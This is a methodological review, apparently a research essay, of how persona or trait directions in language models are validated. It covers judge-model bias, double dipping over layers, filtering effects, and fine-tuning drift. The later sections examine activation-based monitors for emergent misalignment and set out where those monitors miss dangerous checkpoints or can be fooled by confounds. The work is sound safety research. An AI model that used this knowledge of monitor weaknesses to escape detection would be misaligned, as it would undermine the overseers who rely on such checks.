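A judge's score also depends on details of the scoring prompt that are unrelated to the reply. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had five models rate response quality from 1 to 5 and then changed only the scoring prompt. Listing the rubric's levels in a different order, or labelling them with letters or Roman numerals, changed between 16 and 28 per cent of GPT-4o's scores, depending on the change and the dataset. Adding a reference answer with a score of 5 changed about 46 per cent. Reversing the order of the levels changed up to 46 per cent of the scores from Qwen3-8B, a smaller model.

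These were ratings of quality, and the results may differ for a trait rubric scored from 0 to 100. Changed scores don't necessarily distort a correlation, since a new rubric might shift all the scores by similar amounts. The rubric's wording matters more if it makes the judge give higher scores for a feature that also lies along the trait direction.

The persona-vector recipe makes it fairly likely that the judge's scores and the projections respond to the same wording. Feng and colleagues describe a pipeline in which one model writes the contrasting system prompts, the questions and the rubric, all from the same description of the trait. If both the empathetic instruction and the rubric mention validating feelings, replies with that phrase may get a higher score and also a higher projection. A rubric written by someone who has not seen the instructions would reduce this overlap.

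Inconsistency between repeated ratings is easier to fix. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judge models each rate the quality of every response ten times. The most consistent judges gave their most common rating 70 to 80 per cent of the time, and the least consistent only 40 to 50 per cent. Many of the differences between a judge's ratings may be small, though. In the essay audit, nine of the 12 judges had a reliability of at least 0.80 from a single rating. By the attenuation formula, that level of inconsistency would lower a correlation by at most about a tenth.

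Girrbach and colleagues also found that scores clustered near the top of the scale. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B gave both responses the same score in about 42 per cent of the pairs in which GPT-4 had a preference. A ten-point scale reduced this to about 27 per cent. Frequent ties can hide real differences between responses, leaving little variation in the scores for a projection to correlate with.

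Trait scores can cluster at both ends of the scale instead. Zeng and colleagues instructed a fine-tuned variant of gpt-oss-20b to be evil, and its replies had an average evil score of 55.6 with a standard deviation of 41.0. On a scale from 0 to 100, the largest possible standard deviation with that average is 49.7, which would require every score to be 0 or 100. Most of the scores must therefore have been near one end or the other.

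A correlation in such a batch mainly compares two groups. If the low-scoring replies are refusals, a direction that detects only refusal will correlate strongly with the evil scores. Recomputing the correlation without the refusals would show whether the projection also distinguishes mildly evil replies from very evil ones. This check is easy with the scoring prompt in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, which treats refusals separately.

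### One judge for extraction and testing

In the standard method, the judge first selects the replies used to extract the direction and later scores the replies used to test it. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), for example, GPT-4.1-mini does both. In *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026), the same model scores the extraction replies, and its trait scores also help choose the layer. This is circular because filtering can build the judge's bias into the direction, and sharing that bias then improves the direction's test results.

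Suppose a judge adds 20 points for empathy whenever a reply contains the word "feel". A model writes 200 replies under empathetic prompts, of which 100 deserve a score of 80 and 100 deserve 40. It also writes 200 replies under cold prompts, of which 100 deserve 40 and 100 deserve 20. In all four groups, half the replies contain the word. The filter keeps scores above 50 from the empathetic prompts and scores below 50 from the cold ones:

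| | Kept, with "feel" | Kept, without "feel" | Share with "feel" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic prompts | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| Cold prompts | 50 | 100 | 33% |

The word "feel" was equally common on both sides before filtering but is twice as common on the empathetic side afterward, so the difference of means now includes the word's effect on the activations. In the test, "feel" raises both the projection and the judge's score.

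The size of this effect depends on how many replies score near the threshold. In the example, half the replies deserve a score of 40, so the 20-point bonus can push them over the threshold of 50. If nearly all the scores are close to 0 or 100, the bonus changes few decisions and the filter adds little contamination. Even then, the judge's bias can affect the test scores, and the instructions may have made the word more common on one side.

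### Interpolation between judged anchors

*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* proposes persona-vector neutral interpolation, a method that relies less on the judge. It estimates how strongly a model shows a trait under a neutral prompt, but the judge scores only replies to prompts that promote or discourage the trait. The average scores for these two groups, $s_{\text{pos}}$ and $s_{\text{neg}}$, serve as anchors, and the model's activations determine where the neutral replies fall between them.

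Let $\bar h_{\text{pos}}$, $\bar h_{\text{neg}}$ and $\bar h_{\text{neu}}$ be the average activations under the three kinds of prompt. The position of the neutral replies is

$$c = \frac{(\bar h_{\text{neu}} - \bar h_{\text{neg}}) \cdot (\bar h_{\text{pos}} - \bar h_{\text{neg}})}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{pos}} - \bar h_{\text{neg}} \rVert^2} ,$$

which the method limits to the range from 0 to 1. The estimated trait score is then

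$$\hat s = s_{\text{neg}} + c\,(s_{\text{pos}} - s_{\text{neg}}) = (1-c)\,s_{\text{neg}} + c\,s_{\text{pos}} .$$

With anchors of 10 and 90 and $c = 0.4$, the estimate is 42. If the judge overrates every reply by 8 points, the estimate also rises by 8. If it overrates only the trait-promoting replies by 8 points, the estimate rises by 3.2. The method therefore removes only errors the judge would have made specifically on neutral replies. The paper acknowledges that absolute scores can reflect the judge's preferences, and mainly claims that the estimates vary less between prompts.

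Over ten sets of questions, the extraversion score of Qwen-2.5-7B was more stable with interpolation (standard deviation 2.5) than when the judge scored open-ended answers directly (15.3). But a stable estimate can still be wrong, and the two methods disagreed on the neuroticism of Llama-3-8B, where interpolation gave an average of about 32 and direct scoring gave about 12.

This gap may exist because interpolation assumes the judge's scores rise in a straight line along the direction. If scores stay close to 0 for a while and then climb quickly, interpolation gives too high a score to a model near the low end. Near the high end it gives too low a score, which is consistent with Llama's conscientiousness score falling from about 98 with direct scoring to 87 with interpolation. Without human ratings, it isn't clear which method was more accurate.

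The estimate isn't independent of the projection either, because $c$ is itself a projection. If the trait-promoting replies are chattier as well as more extraverted, a chatty neutral style will raise $c$. Using $\hat s$ as the trait score in a test of projections would therefore mean correlating the projections partly with themselves. The method does avoid the filtering problem, because it averages over all the replies regardless of their scores.

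### Agreement between judge models

Researchers usually defend a judge model's scores by showing that other judges agree with them. Feng and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the same steered replies for ten traits at four steering strengths. The three judges' average scores were within 3.4 points of each other for every trait and strength. On inventiveness, all three averages rose from a little over 40 at the lowest strength to about 96 at the highest.

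The effects of steering were therefore not unique to GPT-4.1-mini's scores. But the check compares only averages, and three judges could give the same average at a given steering strength while ranking the replies quite differently. The check is therefore weak evidence that the scores of individual replies are reliable, and those scores matter most for a within-prompt correlation.

Zeng and colleagues wanted to use gpt-oss-20b as a judge they could run themselves. They compared it with GPT-4.1-mini on steered replies from a third model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so that neither judge scored its own replies. For evil, hallucination and sycophancy, the two judges' scores changed in similar ways across layers and steering strengths, though they compared the curves by eye and reported no measure of agreement. In the main study, gpt-oss-20b also scored its own replies, and they acknowledge that ruling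 out correlated bias there would require an independent judge.

Perfect agreement would show only that the judges are reliable. In the example with flowery language, two judges swayed by it agree perfectly, while two noisy but unbiased judges correlate at only 0.50, so choosing judges by agreement would favour the swayed pair. Averaging over a larger panel doesn't help if all its members like flowery language, because the average approaches $T + G$ instead of $T$.

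The essay audit shows that judges from different companies can share a bias. On all four sets of English essays, all 11 judges gave lower average scores than the trained human raters. A lower average alone would not affect a correlation, but on two of the sets, all 11 judges were also harsher on strong essays than on weak ones. Detecting either pattern required comparing the judges' scores with human ratings.

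A bias shared by all the judges on a panel can appear in the panel's statistics as a real difference between essays. Sunkavalli divided the variance in the Brazilian scores among several sources. Differences between essays on the same topic accounted for 56.7 per cent, the judges' severity for 16.7 per cent, particular judges' reactions to particular essays for 14.3 per cent, and variation between repeated ratings for 7.8 per cent. If all 12 judges favoured long words, that preference would count toward the 56.7 per cent as though it were a difference in essay quality.

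A result from Cao and colleagues may be another example. When judges preferred different responses overall, they still agreed 89.2 per cent of the time about which response hallucinated more, but only 64.2 per cent of the time about which was more factually accurate. These should be nearly the same question. Perhaps the judges share a cue for hallucination, such as a confident tone, that has little to do with accuracy, but Cao and colleagues didn't test this.

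### Human raters, second judges and forced choices

Human ratings are the most direct check on a bias that judge models share. In the study by Feng and colleagues, experts agreed closely with the judge without knowing the steering strength or each other's ratings. But the correlation for each trait comes from only 20 replies, five at each of four strengths. Most of the agreement could come from differences between strengths, as it could from differences between system prompts when replies are pooled across them.

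Moskvoretskii and colleagues used an even easier test. They chose pairs of replies in which the judge had scored one below 20 for evil and the other above 70, and asked people which was more evil. One rater agreed with the judge on 28 of 30 pairs and another on 29. A bias of 20 points could not reverse the order of such scores, so this test would miss the bias in the example with "feel". A harder test would use replies to one system prompt, include many with middling scores, and hide both the projection and the judge's score from the raters.

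Human ratings are noisy too. On the English essays, two trained raters' scores correlated at only 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the set. At a correlation of 0.70, a judge that perfectly captured what the raters had in common would correlate with either one at only $\sqrt{0.70} \approx 0.84$. People can also share a judge's biases. If readers also mistake flowery language for empathy, comparing the judge's scores with theirs won't reveal the error.

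For some traits, behaviour is a better check than anyone's impression. Sun and Zhang also recorded what their model did in each game, such as how many dollars it shared. Although GPT-4.1-mini extracted these decisions from the text, a general impression is unlikely to affect how it reads an amount. But few traits have such a clear behavioural measure.

Using a second judge takes much less work, because it only needs to score the test replies. This removes errors peculiar to the judge that filtered the extraction data, such as a tendency to give higher scores to replies containing the word "feel". If the correlation falls sharply with the new judge, the first judge's bias may have inflated it, or the new judge may be noisier. If the correlation stays about the same, the two judges may still share a bias, especially if they come from the same company. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for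 Preference-Aligned Generation* adds ratings from GPT-4o to those from GPT-4.1-mini, but both are OpenAI models.

Forced choices address some of the problems with numerical scores. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), the steered model takes a personality test by choosing answers from a fixed list. This removes the need for a judge, but it measures how the model describes itself instead of how it behaves. The prompt can also override the steering. In some tests with a prompt describing an extroverted person, the answers stayed extroverted at every steering strength.

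A judge can also make forced choices between replies of equal length, although trait studies don't seem to have tried this. The judge would choose the more sycophantic of two replies, and the researcher would count how often that was the reply with the higher projection. This removes the effects of severity, clustering and length. The judge should see each pair in both orders, since some models favour whichever reply comes first. With 200 pairs, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. But replies of equal length can still differ in how flowery they are, and a judge that mistakes flowery language for sycophancy will choose the wrong reply in both orders.

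## Selection of responses, traits and layers

Studies of trait directions usually discard some responses, then drop some traits and choose one layer. Even with an unbiased judge, each of these choices can make the correlation between projection and trait score higher than it would be on new data.

### Filtering the extraction responses

The usual filter drops replies that score on the wrong side of 50. Using it on the extraction data changes the direction, whereas using it on the test data changes the correlation $r$ without affecting the direction.

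The filter can improve a direction. Suppose a model told to be cruel obeys only half the time. Cruelty is 1 in the replies that obey and 0 in all the others, including every reply to the kind instructions. Every reply to a cruel instruction also carries a trace of the instruction's wording, of size 0.6 along a direction $b$ orthogonal to the cruelty direction $a$. Without a filter, the difference of means is $0.5\,a + 0.6\,b$, which has a cosine of 0.64 with $a$. Removing the disobedient replies changes the difference to $a + 0.6\,b$ and raises the cosine to 0.86. The judge's biases can offset some of this gain, as can removing more replies to some questions than to others.

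### Filtering the test responses

The same filter can seriously distort a test. Suppose a test uses 100 replies to cruel instructions and 100 to kind ones. The judge scores 70 of the first group and 30 of the second at 80, and the rest at 20, so instruction and score correlate at 0.4. If the projection responds only to the wording of the instruction, and correlates with it at 0.8, then its correlation with the scores is $0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.32$.

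The filter removes the 30 low-scoring replies to cruel instructions and the 30 high-scoring replies to kind ones. Instruction and score agree in every remaining case, so the correlation between projection and score rises to 0.8. Only the 60 discarded replies could have shown that the projection depends on the instruction rather than the behaviour.

Sun and Zhang describe this filter only for the pairs they used to build their vectors, not for the game responses they used to test the vectors.

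A researcher might also test a direction only on the replies with the highest and lowest trait scores, perhaps because those in the middle look ambiguous. Psychologists call this the extreme groups approach. *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach* (Preacher, Rucker and colleagues, 2005) cites an example from 1900, when Alfred Binet compared the five most intelligent and six least intelligent children in a class of 32.

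Dropping the middle spreads out the scores that remain. If the scores are normally distributed and the researcher keeps a fraction $p$ at each end, their standard deviation grows by the factor

$$k = \sqrt{1 + \frac{z\,\phi(z)}{p}} ,$$

where $z$ is the cutoff in standard deviations and $\phi(z)$ is the height of the normal curve there. If the projection depends linearly on the score with constant scatter, a correlation of $r$ in the full data becomes

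$$r' = \frac{k\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + k^2 r^2}} .$$

For the top and bottom quarters, $p = 0.25$, $z = 0.674$ and $\phi(z) = 0.318$, so $k = 1.36$. This raises a true correlation of 0.30 to about 0.39. Using only the top and bottom tenths raises it to 0.49. The direction is the same in both cases, and its projections still correlate with the trait score at 0.30 across ordinary replies.

The slope of the line relating projections to scores does not have this bias, as Preacher (2015) points out, so it is useful to report the slope in raw units alongside $r$. He also advises against using correlations from extreme groups in meta-analyses.

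If people can rate only 100 replies, there is a decent argument for using extreme groups, because choosing replies from the two ends gives a better chance of detecting a linear relation than choosing 100 at random. Preacher and colleagues accept this, but the advantage disappears if the researcher already has scores for every reply and then discards the middle, which is the normal situation with a judge model.

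The formula also applies when opposed instructions, rather than deletion, spread out the trait scores. Suppose the standard deviation of trait scores is three times as large in a batch of deliberately sycophantic and candid replies as in ordinary chats. Then $k = 3$, and a correlation of 0.30 in ordinary chats becomes 0.69 in the batch. The higher figure is correct for that batch, but anyone who plans to monitor ordinary chats needs the lower one.

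### Coherence and refusal filters

Wu and Henriksson keep a response only if it scores at least 50 for both coherence and the intended trait. The coherence threshold keeps gibberish out of the data used to build the direction. But if the trait and some other property both affect whether a response is coherent, removing incoherent responses can create a correlation between the two that wasn't there before. Statisticians call this selection on a common effect, or collider bias.

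Suppose a batch has 400 replies, in which sycophancy and length are independent. Strong sycophancy and great length together usually make the model ramble, so the filter removes most of the replies that have both:

| Replies that pass the coherence filter | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly sycophantic | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

Among the survivors, sycophancy and length correlate at −0.30. A projection that falls as length increases, but is otherwise unrelated to sycophancy, would therefore correlate positively with the trait scores. If the researcher also extracted the direction from these survivors, using the strongly sycophantic replies as the positive set, only 20 per cent of the positive replies would be long, compared with 50 per cent of the negative ones. The direction would then point partly toward short replies, which would raise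 the correlation between its projections and the trait scores.

Filtering that depends on both sycophancy and length does not always create a link between them. Suppose the two are independent before filtering, and strong sycophancy and great length each halve a reply's chance of being kept, regardless of the other. They then stay independent among the replies that are kept. Filtering links them when their combined effect is larger or smaller than the two separate effects multiplied together. A researcher can check for this by correlating the trait scores with length before and after filtering.

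Strong traits sometimes make replies less coherent, at least under steering. When Sun and Zhang steered strongly in either direction along their altruism vector, the model's stated reasons stopped matching its final choices, and it occasionally switched between English and Chinese. A coherence filter would therefore remove more steered replies at the extremes.

Refusals can create a correlation in the same way. A model might refuse to write anything cruel unless the request is framed as fiction. Its cruel replies would then be mostly fictional, so a direction that only detects storytelling would correlate with cruelty. The scoring prompt that Lu and colleagues use for traits returns the label "refusal" instead of a number, so refusals drop out of any correlation unless someone assigns them a score. Scoring them all as zero would favour a direction that only detects refusal. A result that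 holds under only one of these treatments may come from how refusals were handled rather than from the trait.

### Traits that drop out

Researchers also leave out traits that a model does not show clearly enough. Lu and colleagues started with 240 traits and kept those with at least ten prompt pairs whose scores differed by 50 points or more. Each trait had only five pairs of system prompts, so the ten must be combinations of a prompt pair and a question, and there seem to have been 1,200 of these per trait. This lenient rule apparently removed at most one trait, since the later analysis has 240 components for two of the models and 239 for the third.

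Missing traits matter more when they follow a pattern. Zeng and colleagues report results for only 52 of 53 traits in gpt-oss-20b, because the model refused to produce positive examples of "evil". They classed another five traits in that model as intractable, compared with one in Qwen3-8B. A trait counted as intractable if the model rarely showed it and steering raised its score by no more than 10 points, or if extraction gave no usable signal. These cases were concentrated among harm-related traits and bad habits in a clinician. Safety training probably explains some of them, so the missing traits include ones that people would most like to monitor.

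A failed extraction doesn't mean the model lacks a direction for the trait. Zeng and colleagues extracted an evil vector from a fine-tuned variant of gpt-oss-20b that would comply, then added it to the original model. At the best layer and the strongest setting, the average evil score reached 61.6. This shows that the vector can change the original model's behaviour, but not whether projections onto it track evil in that model.

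A model can also show a trait so consistently that its scores hardly vary. Both of Zeng and colleagues' models were already resourceful, collaborative and goal-oriented without steering. A narrow spread of scores lowers the correlation, by the same formula that describes how extreme groups raise it. If the spread is half as large, a correlation of 0.60 falls to 0.35. The directions for such traits may be fine, but dropping the traits for their low correlations would make the method look more general than it is.

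An average over the surviving traits therefore covers only traits that the model can show and hide when told to. Suppose a study starts with 20 traits, drops five that fail, and reports an average correlation of 0.80 for the other 15. If the missing correlations could be anywhere from 0 to 1, the average for all 20 is between 0.60 and 0.85. Readers can do this calculation only if the study lists the traits that failed.

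### The best of 28 layers

If the correlation is computed at every layer and only the highest is reported, that value is partly due to luck, which will not carry over to new responses.

Choosing the layer with the highest correlation inflates the reported correlation, even when no layer is related to the trait. With $n$ observations, a null correlation has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, or 0.23 for $n = 20$. The largest of 28 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 28 independent layers unrelated to the trait would therefore have a correlation of about 0.46 on average, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.44 for 20 observations.

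Real layers are far from independent, because each one adds only a small update to the residual stream. If 28 layers carried as much independent variation as five, the figure would be 0.27. More observations reduce it further:

| Observations | Average best $r$, 28 independent null layers | Average best $r$, 5 independent null layers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

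If most of the variation lies between system prompts, the relevant row is the one for the number of prompts, not replies. Other choices add to the inflation. For example, trying three ways of averaging over tokens at each of 28 layers gives 84 candidates. With 20 observations, the best of 84 independent null correlations averages about 0.54.

Neuroscientists had a long argument about a more extreme version of this problem. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) surveyed the researchers behind 55 articles that correlated brain activity with personal traits. Some of the correlations seemed too high to be possible, given how noisy both measurements were. One article reported a correlation of 0.96 between proneness to anxiety and activity in a small brain region.

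In 28 of the 53 articles whose authors replied, the researchers correlated the trait with activity in each of thousands of voxels, the small cubes into which a scanner divides the brain. They then picked the voxels with high correlations and used the same data to report the correlation in those voxels. Vul and colleagues simulated this procedure with pure noise, using 10 subjects and 10,000 voxels, and obtained very high correlations with convincing scatter plots. They also picked a set of stocks from 3,315 candidates and found that it correlated at −0.87 with temperatures on an Alaskan island over ten trading days.

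*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) uses the term "double dipping" for the general mistake of using the same data to select something and then to analyse it. The analysis can be circular even when the two steps use different statistics. The MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, describes a simulation in which researchers choose a brain region by comparing conditions A and D, then compare A with B in that region. The true difference between A and B is zero, but it comes out as significant because both comparisons use the same noisy data from A. It is likewise circular to choose the layer that best separates positive from negative replies and then report $r$ on those same replies.

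Double dipping can also make a direction look more specific than it is. Vul and colleagues discuss a study in which activity in one brain region correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women. The researchers had picked the region for its correlation in men, so only the men's figure was inflated. Researchers studying trait directions would repeat this mistake if they chose the layer where projections correlated best with sycophancy scores, then cited the low correlation between the same projections and humour scores as evidence of specificity.

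In *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, Yarkoni (2009) agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but mainly blamed small samples combined with strict significance thresholds. Choosing the best of 28 layers doesn't involve such thresholds, but the inflation it causes still depends on sample size, and is small with a thousand independent observations.

### Choosing a layer by its steering effect

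Many studies choose the layer by how well steering works there. Zeng and colleagues define the best layer as the one where steering raises the trait score most, which was usually layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b. Sun and Zhang chose layer 20 because its effects were stable and interpretable. If the correlation is computed on separate, unsteered replies, this choice largely avoids double dipping, because chance variation in the steering results has little to do with chance variation in the projections.

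The layer may still be a poor one for reading the trait. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) studied simple completions in Gemma-2-2B, such as naming the next day of the week. A small trained network could recover the right answer from layer 5 with 91 per cent accuracy, but steering at layer 13 had essentially no effect. Steering worked only near the end of the model's 26 layers. Because the network was nonlinear, a simple projection might not have found the answer at layer 5. Even so, a layer's failure to steer is weak evidence that it lacks the information.

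Depth alone can make correlation and steering effect rise together across layers, which weakens this pattern as a defense of a chosen layer. Billa measured how often each layer's activations, passed directly through the model's output vocabulary, gave the right answer. Across five tasks and 26 layers, this accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.777 with the steering effect, but both increased with depth. After controlling for layer number, the linear correlation was 0.507. For geography questions, the corresponding figures were 0.758 and 0.372. The rank and linear correlations are not quite comparable, but depth clearly accounts for some of the association.

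### Nested splits and choices fixed in advance

The simplest way to avoid selection is to choose the layer before seeing any results. Wu and Henriksson did this by using the middle layer of each model for every trait. A study can also report the correlation at every layer. The equivalent for brain scans, according to a Discover article on the neuroscience dispute, is to analyse all locations equally and correct for the number of tests.

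If the researcher must use the data to choose the layer, they need three separate sets of responses. They compute a direction for each layer from the extraction set, then use the selection set to choose the layer, the token positions and any other settings. With those settings fixed, they compute one correlation on the test set. The trait-score filter should apply only to the extraction set, and any coherence or refusal rule for the test set needs to be fixed beforehand.

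The selection and test sets should not share questions or system prompts. If they do, a layer that happens to suit a shared prompt will look good in both. Keeping the sets separate removes only the effect of chance on the selection. A confound such as length will still produce much the same correlation in every set where it is present.

Splitting a small set of prompts leaves too few for a precise test. If twenty prompts are divided equally between selection and testing, the test has only ten, and a correlation of 0.50 across ten prompt averages has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.19 to 0.86. Nested cross-validation makes better use of the data. The researcher divides the prompts into, say, five groups and sets one aside for testing. The researcher then uses the other four to determine the direction and the layer, splitting them further to keep extraction and selection separate.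 The procedure is repeated until each group has been used as the test set.

Different rounds may choose different layers, so the average of the five test correlations describes the whole procedure, including how it chooses a layer. If the choices vary between layer 8 and layer 24, the data don't identify a best layer, and a paper that reports results for only one layer should also report how the others performed.

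## Projection shifts after fine-tuning

Researchers also use trait directions to compare a model with an earlier version of itself. They run the same prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and see how far the average projection has moved. Let $\bar h^{(0)}$ be the original model's average activation over the prompts, and $\bar h^{(k)}$ the average at checkpoint $k$, a copy of the model saved during training. The fine-tuning shift along a unit trait direction $v$ is

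$$\Delta s^{(k)} = v \cdot \bar h^{(k)} - v \cdot \bar h^{(0)} .$$

Using the same prompts before and after fine-tuning keeps differences in topic and wording from affecting the comparison. But fine-tuning changes many things about a model at once, and any of these changes can shift the projection.

### Drift that any training causes

Suppose every fine-tune moves the average activation along the same unit vector $g$, by an amount $m$ that grows with the strength of the training (more steps or a higher learning rate, for example). The shift along a trait direction $v$ is then $\Delta s = m\,(v \cdot g)$. Suppose harmful behaviour also increases in proportion to $m$, because stronger training undoes more of the model's safety training. Across a set of fine-tuned models, the shift and the behaviour then correlate perfectly for any direction with a positive $v \cdot g$. With $v \cdot g = 0.02$,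 the shift is a fiftieth of $m$, but the correlation is still 1 because correlation doesn't depend on scale. A direction for an unrelated trait, such as fondness for gardening, could therefore correlate with harmful behaviour as well as a direction for evil does.

Real training can be nearly this uniform. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on seven datasets and measured the shifts along seven trait directions. In LLaMA 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, nearly every dataset shifted the seven projections in similar proportions, toward less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. The cosine similarity with this common pattern was about 0.98 for both school maths and bad medical advice, and only the size of the shifts separated the two. Someone who looked only at the sign of the power-seeking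 shift would wrongly conclude that training on school maths makes a model more power-seeking. In Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, harmless datasets followed the pattern less closely, so the proportions also helped distinguish them from harmful ones.

A changed output format can have the same effect. A model trained on forum comments will write shorter and blunter replies, which can change both the projections and a judge's empathy scores. Longer training on these comments would increase both changes, so the projections would seem to predict the loss of empathy. Nghiem and colleagues avoid part of this problem by reading activations at the last input token.

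### Seven traits as a monitor

Fine-tuning on the harmful datasets in this study can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow harmful data starts behaving harmfully in other areas too. For example, a model trained on insecure code may start praising dictators. Generating and judging answers at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute, so Nghiem and colleagues tried to detect the misalignment from activations alone.

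The researchers built directions for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. Each direction came from five positive and five negative system prompts, combined with 30 questions. They then fine-tuned the models with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. At each checkpoint, they ran 115 neutral prompts and computed the projection shift along each of the seven directions. They divided each shift by the length of the original model's average activation to put the models on a similar scale.

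In the behavioural test, each checkpoint answered 72 open-ended questions, and GPT-4o rated the answers for alignment from 0 to 100. After refusals, code and incoherent text were excluded, a checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6 per cent of the remaining answers scored below 30. If all 72 answers are usable, a checkpoint needs five answers below 30 to be labelled dangerous, so one answer can change the label.

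For each model, they fitted a monitor that predicts the misalignment rate from the shifts, using runs on four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, a mixture with some harmful compliance, and school maths. They tested it on 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous, from 36 runs on three other datasets. They also tried other inputs, including an evil persona direction built with the standard recipe and the total size of the activation drift regardless of direction. AUROC in the table below is the same as AUC.

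| Input | Regression method | Dangerous missed | Safe flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven traits | Ridge | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| Evil persona direction | Ridge | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Evil persona direction | Random forest | 14.7% | 8.4% | 0.932 |
| Total drift size | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Training loss | Random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

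Ridge regression predicts with a weighted sum, while a random forest averages many decision trees, so it can fit thresholds and interactions. With ridge regression, the seven traits ranked checkpoints no better than the evil direction alone, so their advantage appears only with a more flexible method. Even then, a third method, gradient boosting, flagged 11.6 per cent of the safe checkpoints instead of 2.0 per cent. The paper's main table gives the evil direction only with ridge regression, which had done better on the calibration data, so its main comparison changes both the input and the method.

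The evil direction had an AUROC of 0.939, lower than the 0.959 for total drift size, which contains no information about any trait. The evil direction's AUROC is therefore weak evidence that it tracks evil. This doesn't show that drift size is the better monitor, because the gap is small and the evil direction missed fewer dangerous checkpoints at the chosen threshold. The comparison may also be slightly unfair to the evil direction, because its shifts came from only 20 prompts.

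Comparing the seven alignment traits with other sets of seven directions gives better evidence for the traits. Using random forests in every case, the monitor missed 1.8 per cent of dangerous checkpoints with the alignment traits, 36.9 per cent with seven style-like concepts such as verbosity, formality and warmth, and 43.9 per cent on average with seven random directions. So the low miss rate isn't just the result of giving a flexible method any seven numbers. However, Nghiem and colleagues chose the layer by how well the alignment traits steered the model there, which may have put the style concepts at some disadvantage.

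This still doesn't show that each projection tracks the trait it is named after. The honesty shift alone missed only 2.8 per cent of the dangerous checkpoints, but that doesn't establish that misaligned models become dishonest. When Nghiem and colleagues removed traits one at a time, honesty was the most useful of the seven for Mistral and the second least useful for LLaMA and Qwen. The median rank correlation between models' orderings of the traits was only 0.04. The researchers advise treating the traits as a joint coordinate system, not as separate behavioural probes.

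The monitor also has to be fitted on dangerous runs. When it was refitted without any of the harmful-advice datasets, but with one about reckless sports, it missed 7.6 per cent of dangerous checkpoints in the advice runs. When the sports dataset was also removed, it missed 68 per cent. This left almost no dangerous checkpoints in the calibration data for LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma, and the monitor missed every dangerous test checkpoint from those models.

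### How much 468 checkpoints are worth

Each run in this study contributed 13 checkpoints, ten training steps apart. Each checkpoint starts from the previous one's weights, so the two usually have similar activations and behaviour. If the projection and the misalignment rate both rise steadily during a run, their correlation across the 13 points will be near 1. Misalignment will also correlate strongly with the step number and anything else that rises steadily. The 13 points are therefore closer to one observation, that both quantities rose, than to 13 independent ones.

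Nghiem and colleagues compute confidence intervals by resampling whole runs, which allows for dependence between checkpoints from the same run. The evil direction's false positive rate is 25.5 per cent, with an interval from 11.8 to 42.0 per cent. The usual formula, which treats the 251 safe checkpoints as independent, would give about 20 to 31 per cent. The wider interval is what roughly 32 independent checkpoints would give.

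Even the 36 runs are not fully independent, because they consist of three random seeds for each of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and runs that differ only in seed tend to behave alike. The runs also cover only three datasets, so they provide limited evidence of how the monitor would perform on a new kind of training data.

With so few datasets, the subject of the training data is a confound. All 12 runs that stayed below 6 per cent used sequences of numbers, and all 24 that crossed the threshold used risky financial advice or subtly wrong professional advice. Within those 24 runs, the safe checkpoints are mostly early. A monitor could therefore score well by detecting whether a model had been trained on advice, and for how long. The confound applies to every input in the table, so it doesn't explain why the seven traits did better than the rest, but it makes each AUROC hard to interpret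 on its own.

Correlating the changes between successive checkpoints, instead of the levels, would remove a steady trend. But it would be noisy, because a single answer out of 72 changes the misalignment rate by 1.4 percentage points.

### Benign and dangerous training on the same prompts

To separate the effect of harmful content from that of training in general, Nghiem and colleagues used the reckless-sports dataset, where each answer endorses dangerous behaviour. GPT-4o wrote a safety-conscious answer to each prompt. The researchers trained each model on either 1,000 dangerous answers or the 1,000 matching safe ones, with three seeds per model and answer set, for 24 runs in total. The table shows the results at the end of training. Drift is the length of the seven-trait shift vector, and the predictions come from the random forests fitted earlier. The drift ratios for Mistral and Gemma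 are approximate because they use the midpoints of the published intervals.

| Model | Misalignment, dangerous / benign | Benign drift as share of dangerous | Predicted misalignment, dangerous / benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 22.2% / 0% | 72% | 16.3% / 3.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.4% / 0.46% | 65% | 6.4% / 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.4% / 0% | about 36% | 14.7% / 4.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.7% / 0% | about 31% | 16.3% / 0.6% |

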